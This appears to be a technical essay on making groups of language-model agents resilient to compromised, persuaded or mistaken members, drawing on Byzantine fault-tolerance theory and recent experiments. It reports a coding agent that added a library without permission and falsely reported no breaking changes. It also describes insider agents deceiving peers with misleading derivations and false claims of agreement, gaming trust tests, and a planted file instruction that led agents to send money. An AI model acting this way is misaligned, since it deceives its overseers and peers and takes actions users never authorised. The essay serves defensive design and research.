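An agent that the attacker has just released is hard to classify because it follows the rules again, but its memory may still hold a value that the attacker planted. *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults* (Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues, 2016) gives the group size needed to tolerate such agents when the group agrees on numbers by trimming. A group of n agents needs n > 3a + 2s + b, where a agents can send different wrong values to different receivers, s agents send the same wrong value to everyone, and b agents are visibly faulty,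 for instance because they stay silent. If the attacker controls f = 2 agents at a time, up to two more have just been released.

| What a just-released agent does | Requirement | Agents needed for f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows it was compromised; the attacker can move only along with a message | n > 3f | 7 |
| Knows it was compromised and stays silent for a round | n > 4f | 9 |
| Doesn't know, and sends everyone the same corrupted value | n > 5f | 11 |
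| Doesn't know, and sends out messages the attacker prepared | n > 6f | 13 |

Seven agents can therefore withstand one moving intruder in all four cases, but two intruders only in the first. Bonnet, Defago and colleagues (2014) proved that exact agreement also needs 5f + 1 participants in the third case.

Some protocols need fewer agents. *An Improved Approximate Consensus Algorithm in the Presence of Mobile Faults* (2017) presents an algorithm that needs eight agents instead of nine in the second case. Pan and Potop-Butucaru (2025), in *Mobile Byzantine Agreement in a Trusted World*, add a trusted counter that prevents equivocation. For exact agreement with f = 2, this lowers the number of agents required from seven to five in the first case and from nine to seven in the second.

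### Restoring agents on a timer

All these bounds assume that something eventually removes the attacker from an agent. Castro and Liskov, in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, extended PBFT to do this on a schedule. On each machine, a timer that the attacker cannot reset runs a small monitor in read-only memory, which saves the machine's data and restarts it with clean code. The machine then replaces the keys that others use to authenticate messages to it, and compares its data with the other replicas' to find and repair whatever the attacker changed.

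Every machine restarts this way, whether or not it looks faulty, because an intruder may behave correctly until it controls enough of the group. The restarts are staggered, and a recovering machine keeps taking part, because otherwise restarting a healthy one could push the number of faults above f.

The group can then survive any number of compromises over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the machines become faulty within one "window of vulnerability". In tests on a file server, Castro and Liskov kept this window to 2 to 10 minutes with little effect on speed. If an attacker needs at least ten minutes to break into each machine in a group of seven, a window shorter than 20 minutes can't contain the three break-ins needed to exceed the one-third limit.

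This scheme works poorly for language-model agents for two reasons. Restoring the model and its prompt is easy, but an attacker is more likely to have changed the agent's memory. Healthy file servers hold identical data, so a damaged copy stands out, but each agent keeps its own notes, so there is no majority version to restore. The company could delete the notes and let the agent rebuild them from a shared log, but if the log contains the poisoned document, the agent will read it again.

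Restarting also doesn't remove the weakness that let the attacker in. If one email was enough to compromise an agent, the attacker can send it again right after the restart. Restarting every ten minutes therefore helps little if the agent can be compromised again in ten seconds.

### Persuaded agents still count as honest

Messages from other agents can persuade an agent or infect it. Persuasion changes the agent's answer, as when agent 3 reads agent 6's argument, comes to believe that the release is safe, and votes to approve. An infected agent starts working for someone else. For example, agent 3 might obey an instruction hidden in agent 6's message and repeat it in its own messages.

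A persuaded agent is still honest, so it doesn't count towards f, unlike an infected agent, which is compromised. If agents 6 and 7 persuade three others, "approve" has the five votes it needs. Agreement and validity still hold, because the protocol takes as input only the votes that agents cast after the discussion.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe persuasion with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists use to study how people's opinions change in discussion. Agent i updates its belief in each round by the formula

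b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) [α_i b_i(t) + (1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)].

Here b_i(t) is the probability that agent i assigns to an answer after round t, and s_i is the probability it assigned before the discussion. Its stubbornness γ_i is how strongly it holds to that first opinion. Its inertia α_i is how much weight the rest of the update gives to its current opinion. The share of its attention that it gives to agent j is w_ij, and these shares add up to 1.

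Suppose six honest agents start out certain that a release is unsafe, and one attacker always says that it is safe. The honest agents have no stubbornness (γ = 0), give half the weight to their current opinion (α = 0.5), and split the other half equally among the other six agents. Each round then moves their belief a twelfth of the way toward the attacker's, and after eight rounds they consider the release more likely safe than not. If the discussion continues, they end up fully convinced that it is safe.

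If an attacker never changes its opinion, honest agents will eventually adopt that opinion as long as they have no lasting attachment to their own initial opinions and are all influenced by the attacker, directly or through others. The attacker doesn't need good arguments or much attention, because less attention only slows the process.

A little stubbornness (γ = 0.2) prevents the complete takeover, and the honest agents settle at a 25 percent belief that the release is safe. But an attacker can compensate by being more persuasive than its peers. If it gets more than 36 percent of each agent's attention, instead of a sixth, its opinion accounts for over half of the group's average.

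Abedini and colleagues tested the model on groups running six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, with the attacker prompted to defend a wrong answer. The formula, fitted afterwards, explained 85 to 98 percent of the variation in the agents' reported beliefs. When the last three rounds were left out of the fitting, it still predicted 77 to 97 percent of the variation in beliefs during those rounds.

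The attacker's position made a large difference. The middle column below applies the formula to the seven agents with γ = 0.2. The last column shows, for groups of six, the measured share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one.

| Attacker's position | Honest agents' final belief in the attacker's answer | Measured share misled |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star, where all messages pass through it | 67% | 65% |
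| Group in which everyone is linked | 25% | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 18% for the centre, 12% for the others | 24% |

The two columns measure different things, so only the order is comparable.

### Three remedies and their costs

The formula suggests adding honest agents, making them more stubborn, or having them pay less attention to the attacker.

Doubling the group to 14 agents lowers the honest agents' final belief from 25 to 13 percent, but at least doubles the number of model calls. If the attacker is at the centre of a star network, the formula gives 67 percent regardless of the number of agents, because each honest agent hears only the attacker.

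Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.5 in the group of seven lowers the belief to 8 percent, but honest agents also correct one another less. An agent that starts with a wrong answer then keeps two thirds of its weight on that answer, instead of one third, even if everyone else disagrees.

To make agents pay less attention to the attacker, Abedini and colleagues had the system's owner test each agent on ten questions with known answers. The owner then attached a trust score to every message and told agents to rely on the score. With GPT-5 mini, the share of honest agents misled fell from 19 to 2 percent. But when the attacker answered the ten test questions correctly and lied afterwards, the share rose to 83 percent, because the other agents had been told to believe the attacker.

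Continuing to test agents on a random fifth of later questions reduced this to 35 percent, still worse than having no trust scores. The same was true for three of the five models tested. The experiment may have been too pessimistic in assuming that the attacker knew which questions were the initial test. But an attacker that cares about only one release can be honest about everything else, and no test question reveals in advance whether that release is safe.

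### A trained persuader against a small model

The attackers in those experiments had only a prompt telling them to be stubborn. In November 2026, Ju and colleagues trained an insider to face three honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, so less than a third of the group was compromised. Like any other member, the insider could only read messages, write its own and state an answer.

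In one task, the agents had to converge on the same whole number between 0 and 20 within ten rounds. The insider reduced the share of successful runs from 46 to 14 percent. In the other, the agents debated exam questions for three rounds, and the honest agents' accuracy fell from 69 to 25 percent. A trimming filter raised it back to only 46 percent, and confidence weighting and receiver scoring recovered less.

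The insider was also hard to spot. A language model that read the transcripts identified it in 13 percent of debates, but accused somebody in about 20 percent of debates that had no insider. Among other techniques, the insider wrote derivations that seemed to lead to the wrong answer and claimed that the group had already agreed on it. A program that shows the actual count of answers would expose the false claim of agreement but not the misleading derivations.

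One defence that worked well was training the honest agents on examples of the attack. In tests by Ju and colleagues, the trained agents' accuracy was 68.8 percent with the insider present and 71.3 percent without it. The training also protected them against a persuader from earlier research. However, Ju and colleagues did not retrain the insider against the improved agents and tested only one insider at a time.

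In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much less persuasion. They placed up to three lying agents in a group of five running GPT-4o. At most 3.26 percent of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. The attackers were prompted rather than trained and had only one round of debate, which may explain much of the difference.

Three colluding agents turned the group's final answer from right to wrong on 28 percent of questions. A separate coordinating model reads all five agents' responses and writes the decision, so attackers can succeed by influencing that model without persuading the honest agents. In one run, both honest agents correctly named the film *Avatar*, then changed their answers to "inconclusive" and "ambiguous" after reading that the three attackers had named *Endgame*. The coordinator chose *Endgame*, although neither honest agent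 had adopted it.

Newer models resisted persuasion better. Groups lost 6.9 percent of their right answers when all agents and the coordinator ran GPT-5, and 3.3 percent when they ran GPT-6 Astra. Ju and colleagues' main results may therefore overstate the danger for a group of frontier models, but a persuader built on a frontier model would presumably be more persuasive too.

### Adding a different model, or a different structure

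Using several different models might make a group harder to mislead, since an argument that convinces one may not convince another. But each new model could be the attacker. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*. Two honest agents running Llama 3.1 70B debated hard maths problems with a third agent.

| Third agent | How often honest agents changed their answer in the first exchange | Share of changes that ended on a wrong answer | Honest agents' accuracy after the debate |
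|---|---|---|---|
| Another honest Llama | 12% | 89% | 42% |
| Honest gpt-oss-120b | 42% | 35% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-120b told to mislead | 44% | 90% | 22% |

For the first row, the figures cover all three agents.

Nilayam and colleagues use the third column to calculate when adding an unfamiliar model is worth the risk. That column is nearly the same for the malicious agent as for another Llama (90 against 89 percent), so by their formula, adding the model is worthwhile unless the chance that it is malicious exceeds 98 percent. But the column leaves out how often agents change their answers, and they did so almost four times as often with the malicious agent. An honest newcomer raises final accuracy by 29 points and a malicious one lowers it by 20, so by that measure the break-even chance is 59 percent.

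Mixing models also helped when an attacker was already present. With one malicious Llama in the group, the two honest ones gave up a correct answer on 31 percent of the problems that both had initially solved. Replacing one honest Llama with gpt-oss-120b cut this to 6 percent. Part of the gain may come from gpt-oss-120b being better at maths, since its own answers count towards the result.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared group structures in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent introduce subtle errors in each of six systems running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Performance fell by 23.7 percent in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5 percent in groups of equals, and by 5.5 percent in hierarchies.

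Huang and colleagues never made the deciding agent faulty, which is why their result seems to contradict the finding that a star is most vulnerable. A judge at the top of a hierarchy sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one, but this helps only if the judge is honest. When Liu and colleagues compromised the coordinator, every right answer became wrong. A hierarchy therefore suits a company that can protect one agent much better than the rest.

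### How quickly an infection exceeds the bound

Infection can push the number of compromised agents above the bound f. Suppose every agent reads every other agent's messages, and each message from an infected agent independently infects an honest reader with probability p. With c infected agents out of n, there are c(n − c) such readings per round, so the probability that no new agent is infected in a round is (1 − p)^(c(n − c)).

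If two of seven agents are already infected and f = 2, one new infection breaks the assumption. Each round has ten chances for this to happen. The table gives the probability that at least three agents are infected by the end of the stated round.

| Chance of infection per message | Starting with one, after 3 rounds | Starting with two, after 1 round | Starting with two, after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
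| 1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 29% | 40% | 79% |
| 20% | 94% | 89% | Over 99% |

To keep the risk below 1 percent over three rounds when two agents start infected, p must be below about 1 in 3,000. The calculation assumes that readings are independent, which is doubtful when all agents run the same model.

Restoring agents on a timer slows the spread but may not stop it. At p = 5 percent, the first infected agent infects 0.3 others per round on average. The infection tends to die out only if each infected agent is restored within about three rounds, and even then the number of infected agents may briefly exceed f.

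Published experiments show that instructions can spread between agents, though they don't give a general value for p. Abedini and colleagues cite *Agent Smith* (2024), in which one manipulated image set off a self-reinforcing chain of jailbreaks among agents that could read images. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which the user asked only for a change of address. A shared file contained a planted instruction to open a bill, and the bill contained a request for payment. An agent working alone opened the bill but paid nothing. In a group of five, two agents initially recommended paying. After one round of debate, all five recommended it, and the coordinator sent the money.

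All five agents in this case could read both the planted text and one another's messages, so the effects of the two can't be separated. However, across Liu and colleagues' tests of planted text in office tasks, groups carried out unauthorised actions 1.2 to 3 times as often as single agents. These tests used GPT-4o, and newer models may be harder to infect.

### Which remedies carry a proof

The theorems behind proactive recovery and the bounds for mobile attackers assume a limit on how fast the attacker can compromise agents. Nobody has established such a limit for language models that read untrusted text.

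The results on stubborn agents are also theorems, but they apply only to agents that follow the formula. Even if the formula fits past discussions well, agents may not follow it when an attacker finds a new argument. The evidence for trust scores, adversarial training and mixed models comes from tests against particular attacks.

A proof is possible if software collects a signed vote from each agent before any agent reads another's messages. Suppose the company releases a version only if five of the seven agents approve it both in this private vote and in a second vote after discussion. If at most two agents are compromised during the private vote, at least three honest agents must have approved the release without hearing from an attacker. Persuasion or infection during the discussion cannot change those votes, so the limit of f compromised agents has to hold only until the private vote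 is complete.

Under this rule, discussion can block a version that the agents approved in private, but it can't reverse a private rejection. Honest agents therefore can't correct a wrongful rejection by talking, and a persuasive attacker can still block a version that they all approved. A company might accept those delays for software that may contain a back door. The private vote also doesn't protect against text that every agent reads before voting, such as a comment in the code under review.

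## When an honest majority approves a wrong decision

Honest agents can approve a wrong decision even when a private vote keeps attackers from persuading them. Suppose the new release includes a clean-up script that deletes an old copy of the customer database. The backup log lists a newer copy as complete, so all seven agents approve. But the newer copy is corrupt, and the script will delete the only copy the company could restore. No agent lied, broke a rule or voted twice, and the approval carries seven valid signatures.

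*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) names this failure. Participants can prove their identity, answer on time and follow every rule of the protocol, and still sign an invalid decision. This can happen when no participant is compromised, so limiting the number of compromised participants doesn't prevent it.

### Agreement, validity and safe execution

A signed approval may seem to settle three questions at once, but He and Yu keep them apart.

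| Claim | What it means for the release | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | All honest agents record the same decision | One agent records an approval and another a rejection |
| Semantic validity | The decision meets the company's standard, here that no release may delete the last intact backup | All agents approve, but the newer copy is corrupt |
| Execution safety | After the script has run, the company can still restore its data | The newer copy is intact, but nobody has the key to decrypt it |

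In the last row, the decision is valid but the company still loses its data, because the standard requires an intact backup and doesn't mention the key. A valid decision is safe to carry out only if the standard covers everything that matters.

### Why counting votes is not enough

Some approval rules look only at who voted, how they voted, and which proposal and evidence they voted on. If such a rule ever approves anything, some set of messages makes it approve, such as seven signed approvals of this release based on this backup log. He and Yu compare two situations in which the agents send exactly these messages. In one, the newer copy works and the approval is correct. In the other, the newer copy is corrupt, but the log looks the same and the agents reach the same judgement. The rule has to approve in both because it receives the same messages.

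If nothing limits how honest agents err, they may approve a particular bad proposal every time. Requiring a unanimous vote or giving some agents more weight doesn't help, because the same argument applies to every voting rule of this type.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) turns the same idea into an experimental method. An agent receives identical inputs in pairs of cases, with a claim that is true in one case and false in the other. Because the agent cannot tell the cases apart, the pairs measure how far it relies on what others tell it.

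He and Yu conclude that a protocol can guarantee valid decisions only with at least one of four additions.

1. A deterministic check: a program restores the newer copy and compares the data.
2. A trusted verifier: the company accepts the verdict of a particular person or service, such as its database administrator.
3. Independent evidence: the storage provider supplies a signed record of a successful restore, so the agents don't depend on the backup log.
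4. A measured bound on shared error: tests show how many honest agents are likely to approve the same bad proposal.

A check, a verifier or new evidence can distinguish a working copy from a corrupt one, while a measured bound only limits how often the group approves something bad.

### Two budgets for honest mistakes

He and Yu develop the measured bound into a theory with two budgets alongside f. The safety budget e limits how many honest agents approve the same bad proposal. The liveness budget u limits how many honest agents fail to give usable support to a good one, because they reject it, abstain, miss the deadline or answer in a form that the software can't match with the other votes. Neither budget includes compromised agents. The true number has a small probability of exceeding each budget, δ for e and ε for u.

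Both budgets are necessary because a group that rejects everything has e = 0 but is useless. Unusable support can have trivial causes. If two agents grant the same permission but list its fields in a different order, a program that compares the raw text counts them as supporting different proposals. Another cause appeared in a pilot for *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026), which tested small language models as checkers. The first prompts led both checkers to treat any version change as a failure. A group with that flaw would block every software update.

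### How many votes to require

Let q be the number of approvals that a proposal needs. It has to meet three conditions.

1. A bad proposal can collect at most f votes from compromised agents and e from mistaken honest ones. To keep it from passing, q must exceed f + e.
2. As with ordinary quorums, any two sets of q voters must share an honest agent. They share at least 2q − n members, so this number must exceed f, which means that q must exceed (n + f)/2.
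3. If the compromised agents stay silent, a good proposal can count on n − f − u votes. To let it pass, q must be no higher than that.

The second condition doesn't contain e because an honest agent that misjudges a proposal still votes only once, so it can't support two conflicting decisions.

Suppose a group has 13 agents, with f = 2 and u = 2. The table compares two values of e.

| Condition | If e = 3 | If e = 7 |
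|---|---|---|
| q > f + e | At least 6 | At least 10 |
| q > (n + f)/2 | At least 8 | At least 8 |
| q ≤ n − f − u | At most 9 | At most 9 |
| Thresholds that work | 8 or 9 | None |

With e = 3, the company can choose which kind of error to guard against. A threshold of 8 still works if u rises to 3, while a threshold of 9 still works if e rises to 6.

With e = 7, seven mistaken agents and two compromised ones can produce nine approvals for a bad release, so the company has to require at least ten. But a good release is guaranteed only nine. With a fourteenth agent, a threshold of ten meets all three conditions if neither budget grows. But if the new agent makes the same mistakes as the others, e rises to 8 and again no threshold works.

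A simpler approach would count every mistaken agent as compromised. With f = 2 and e = 3, the one-third limit would then require 3 × 5 + 1 = 16 agents, before allowing for unusable support. The three separate conditions require only 11, even with u = 2.

When e and u are zero, the conditions reduce to the classical rule. The second and third conditions can then both hold only if n > 3f, and when n = 3f + 1, the threshold must be 2f + 1. For the seven agents with f = 2, this is a quorum of five.

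A five-vote quorum leaves little room for honest mistakes. If two honest agents wrongly approve a bad release, it still fails, but a third gives the attackers the five votes they need. If the attackers, agents 6 and 7, stay silent, a good release needs every honest vote, so one wrong rejection blocks it.

Stricter counting also leaves more questions undecided, as Xu and colleagues found on 50 fact-checking tasks with ten agents, two of them compromised. They required the winning verdict to lead by more than f votes, which guarantees that it was the most common verdict among the honest agents. The share of tasks the group settled fell from 90 to 72 percent when the attackers voted without seeing the honest votes, and from 92 to 64 percent when they saw them first. Even under this rule, the group can settle on a wrong verdict if it is the most common one among the honest agents.

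### Estimating the budgets

To estimate e, a company can run its agents on past proposals it knows were bad and count how many honest agents approve each one. It can estimate u in the same way from good proposals. He and Yu describe the procedure but illustrate it with invented numbers, so the size of the budgets for real groups is still unknown.

If the company runs 500 bad test cases and never sees more than e agents approve the same proposal, it can be 95 percent confident that such approvals occur in less than about 0.6 percent of similar cases. To lower that limit to one in a million, it would need about three million bad test cases with the same result.

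He and Yu's example uses δ = 5 percent, which gives a far weaker guarantee than a classical one covering every execution. If an attacker can resubmit a bad proposal and each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of passing, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes.

The estimates also go out of date. He and Yu suggest renewing them every 30 days, and discarding them immediately if a model, its tools or its document sources change. A company that rents models may not notice such a change, because the provider can update a model without announcing it.

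The most serious problem is that an attacker may choose the task. Suppose nine honest agents out of eleven miss a kind of back door that appeared in 2 percent of the bad test cases. The company could still measure e = 3 with δ = 5 percent, since more than three agents were fooled in only 2 percent of cases. An attacker who discovers this weakness will submit only releases with that back door, and nearly all of them will pass.

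He and Yu acknowledge that a budget based on average tasks is invalid here. The bound would have to hold for every task the attacker could submit, or f would have to include every agent the attacker could influence. Testing against attackers can show that e is too low, but failing to find a worse case doesn't prove that none exists. The budgets are therefore better suited to routine changes from trusted sources than to proposals that an outsider can write.

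### When software can check the decision

If a program can check whether a decision is good, the company doesn't need to estimate how often its agents are wrong. *Secure and Efficient Asynchronous Broadcast Protocols* (Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues, 2001) introduced a condition called external validity, which requires every decision to pass a fixed test that all participants know and can compute efficiently. A proposal may come with a proof that makes the test easier to compute. Earlier protocols for choosing among many options guaranteed a particular result only when all honest participants proposed the same value. Otherwise they could settle on a value that no honest participant had proposed, or even on an illegal one.

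Participants can apply the test before they vote. *Quick Order Fairness* (2021) notes that external validity is easy to add to protocols for partially synchronous networks by having each participant test every proposed value. In the backup example, the software around each model would restore the newer copy and refuse to sign an approval if the restore failed. Five approvals always include honest ones, so a release that fails the test can't pass even if all seven models favour it, and e is zero for mistakes that the test covers.

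*Make Every Word Count* (2022) notes that external validity is trivial to satisfy if some known value always passes the test. "Reject" is such a value here, so a group that always rejects would satisfy the condition. The company therefore also needs a condition like ordinary validity, under which the group must approve a release that passes the test if all honest agents favour it.

The other weakness is that a dishonest participant may have proposed the decision that passes the test, as *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* (2020) explains. If several versions pass, a compromised agent can propose the one with a back door that the test doesn't cover.

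Modern blockchains rely on external validity, according to *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023). This means that each decision must pass a validity test. Such tests can establish that a transaction is well formed and signed with the right key, but not that it is a good idea, so a blockchain can correctly process a transaction based on a wrong price. Xia and colleagues cite Moonwell, a blockchain lending service that lost $1.78 million because of a misconfigured oracle, the component that supplies outside data such as prices.

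A fixed test, where one is possible, has practical advantages over asking another model. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into a program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. On an airline benchmark, the program took about 3 microseconds per call and used no model. A language model doing the same job needed 347 model calls over 250 simulations, and the number of tasks that succeeded did not differ significantly. With a locally run model as the checker, the share of tasks that succeeded in all five attempts was 16 percentage points lower than with the program. In security tests, agents attempted the action the attacker wanted in 183 cases, and the program blocked all of them.

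An agent's reassuring report also can't change the result of a fixed rule. In a demonstration in *RAILS* (2026), a coding agent added a software library without permission and reported that it had made no breaking changes. A language model reviewing the work accepted the report and approved the work with a confidence of 0.78. A fixed rule about new libraries caught the violation.

### Semantic Quorum Assurance

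A fixed rule can require a second backup before a deletion, but it is hard to write one that captures the context needed to judge whether opening a firewall is a sensible response to a particular fault. *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, another design by He and Yu, uses a panel of language models for such decisions. It works in five steps.

1. An agent submits a structured proposal that states what it wants to change and which conditions must still hold afterwards. It attaches a tamper-evident record of what it observed.
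2. Software scores the possible consequences. The score depends on the largest risk, such as irreversible deletion, instead of an average, and it rises when evidence is missing.
3. The software selects two, four or seven validators, depending on the score. They run different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. They work in isolation and can't change anything themselves.
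4. Each validator signs a vote tied to the proposal, the evidence and the current version of the system's state. An approval counts for w × c, where w reflects the validator's record in the field and c its calibrated confidence. The total has to reach a threshold that rises with the risk, and validators in critical roles can veto the proposal.
5. A separate execution gate checks the signatures and confirms that the right validators voted. It makes the change only if the system's state has not changed since the vote.

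He and Yu tested this on 120 unsafe and 250 safe proposals for changes to cloud systems, with five runs of each.

| Reviewer | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent, reviewing its own plan | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel running one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The full system approved an unsafe proposal in about two of 600 runs, or 0.3 percent. The rate rose to 6.9 percent without the diversity rules and to 3.7 percent without vetoes. It reached 8.4 percent in a simulation with fully correlated validator failures. The full system's median delay was 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk.

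The comparisons probably overstate the advantage of a mixed panel. The one-model panel used only a compact model, while the mixed panel could also draw on two frontier models, so part of the difference may come from stronger models. The proposing agent had to judge its own plan, and He and Yu did not test a single independent reviewer.

The fixed rules were also at a disadvantage because they had access only to the structured request and its metadata, not the evidence record. He and Yu generated the scenarios from templates and labelled them with programs that used the system's state and the evidence. A program with the same information could therefore have identified the unsafe proposals, at least in this test. In practice, somebody would have to anticipate each hazard and write a rule for it.

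The experiment measured honest mistakes and included no compromised validators. Low-risk proposals went to only two validators, and in a panel that small, one compromised member can pass any proposal if one approval is enough, or block any proposal if both must approve.

He and Yu justify the design partly by stating, mistakenly, that classical Byzantine fault tolerance assumes independent failures. The classical theorems allow for collusion, as He and Yu state in their later paper on honest quorums.

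The 0.3 percent is a share of unsafe proposals, whereas the 5 percent target in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* is a share of all tasks. If one proposal in ten is unsafe, a checker that approves half of the unsafe ones meets that target.

### Putting checks outside the vote

A company can combine the agents' judgement with fixed checks by placing an execution gate between the vote and the release. The gate is a program that no agent controls, and it carries out the release only if at least five agents approve and a test restore of the newer backup succeeds. If all seven agents make the same mistake, a failed restore test still blocks the release. The agents may also notice dangers that nobody has written a test for.

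The gate also has to work from the company's actual requirements. If an attacker changes a requirement before anyone signs it, the signature protects the altered version. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) sets out an experiment to test the hypothesis that signing adds no protection against changes made before the signature.

The newer backup could also fail between the test and the deletion. The system in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* makes its final check inside the database transaction that carries out the change, so nothing can alter the data between the check and the change. For slower checks, He and Yu suggest running the change in an isolated copy of the system and holding back outgoing messages until the approval is complete. If the approval fails, the gate can discard the copy.

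Undoing a change after it has gone live is harder, partly because the agents' notes may still contain the mistake that led to it. In their work on shared evidence logs, He and Yu propose tracing which beliefs depended on the false premise and removing those too. Otherwise, an agent that still believes the newer backup works may propose the same deletion again.

Whoever controls the gate can release anything, so the company may want to run it on several machines. Because the gate's checks are deterministic, the classical protocols can protect it against compromised machines, but a bug in a check would affect every machine.

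## Agents that fail together

A bug in a check that every machine runs can lead to common-mode failure, in which several participants fail together from one cause. For AI agents, the cause could also be a shared model, a shared tool or a poisoned document that they all read. Such a cause can push the number of compromised agents past f all at once, rather than gradually as an infection spreads.

### Where independence comes in

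Byzantine fault tolerance holds against a coordinated adversary as long as at most f machines are faulty. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* makes the common mistake of claiming that it assumes independent failures. The confusion may come from Castro and Liskov's 1999 paper, which states "We assume independent node failures" and two paragraphs later allows an adversary that "can coordinate faulty nodes". These statements are compatible because the theorem requires only the limit of f faulty machines, and independence is a reason to believe that limit will hold. Castro and Liskov therefore recommend giving each machine its own root password and administrator, as well as different software. If every machine had the same password, an attacker who stole it could compromise more than f machines.

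*Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (2026) criticises the bound for hiding such differences. The bound counts every faulty machine equally, although studies of large systems show that some machines fail more often than others, that the risk of failure changes over time, and that faults are correlated.

### The chance of exceeding f

Suppose each of the seven agents has a 5 percent chance of being compromised during a decision, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k of them are compromised is C(7, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(7 − k), where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of seven. The bound f = 2 fails when three or more agents are compromised. Summing the formula from k = 3 to k = 7 gives a 0.38 percent chance of this, or about one decision in 270.

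If there is also a 2 percent chance of an event that compromises all seven agents at once, such as a malicious update to their shared model, the total probability of failure rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0038, or about 2.4 percent. That is about six times the 0.38 percent probability without such an event.

More agents help only against the independent compromises.

| Agents | f | Chance of exceeding f, independent compromises only | With the 2% common event |
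|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 0.38% | 2.37% |
| 13 | 4 | 0.03% | 2.03% |
| 31 | 10 | 0.00002% | 2.00% |

The 2 percent is a common-mode floor. If an event with probability c compromises every copy of a model, a group of those copies exceeds its bound with probability at least c, regardless of its size. The company can lower the floor only by making the event less likely or by including enough agents that the event doesn't affect.

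An analyst can't detect the floor from records of individual agents. In this example, each agent is compromised 6.9 percent of the time, counting both causes. Using only this figure and assuming independence, an analyst would estimate the risk at 0.93 percent for seven agents and 0.13 percent for 13. The true figures are 2.4 and 2.0 percent, so the estimate is further off for the larger group.

### How often models make the same mistake

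Programs written by separate teams can fail together because the teams can find the same part of a problem difficult. Engineers once took a majority vote of such programs' outputs, hoping the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested for independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 versions of the same program written at two universities. Each version was very reliable on its own, but across a million tests, several versions failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict.

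Language models share far more than those teams did, including much of their training text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The rate was 60 percent across 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33 percent for random choices among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

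Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak agents with the best ones available may therefore reduce the total number of mistakes but increase the share that agents make in common.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) shows how shared errors limit a majority vote. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

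The comparison with the best model doesn't isolate the effect of shared errors, because the group also included models that scored below 60 percent. Comparing the vote with the models' average score, which was about 75 percent, is a better test of independence. If 15 models with that average had erred independently, a majority would have been right on at least 98 percent of the questions. The vote beat the average by only about nine points instead of 23.

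Flaws in the questions caused some of the shared errors. A few questions referred to a document that the models never received, and one contained a contradiction. The result is still relevant to real decisions, since a release description with a missing page would mislead all seven agents in the same way.

One measure of the loss is the effective number of independent voters. If the errors of n equally accurate voters have correlation ρ, that number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, the correlation among three voters was 0.96, so they were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9 percent of the time, compared with the 64.9 percent expected from three independent voters of the same accuracy.

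All these studies measured honest errors, which count toward the budget e, not f. They didn't test whether one planted instruction could take over several companies' models. Shared training makes this plausible, but estimating the risk would require running the same attacks against each model.

### What more copies and more models can fix

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the error that remains after aggregating numerical answers. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions that require rough estimates of quantities. Using 30 copies of the same model instead of one reduced error by a median of 1.7 percent. If the copies' errors had been independent and averaged zero on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent.

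They split each error into three parts: the model's overall bias μ, its additional average error on that question, and a random part that differs from answer to answer. If A is the variance of the second part across questions and B is the average variance of the third, the mean of N answers has an expected squared error of

μ² + A + B/N.

Adding more copies reduces only the last term. The floor μ² + A also applies to the median and the trimmed mean, because shifting every answer by the same amount shifts the result by that amount. If seven copies all suggest a first-day rollout about 5 percentage points too high, a trimming filter will discard the most extreme suggestions and still return a figure about 5 points too high.

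After three rounds of debate, the answers within each team were 93 percent less spread out, but the shared error had hardly changed. An observer might mistake the team's growing agreement for improved accuracy.

Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent relative to teams made up of copies of a single one of them. However, no mixture did better than the most accurate model. Most of the models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to frontier models.

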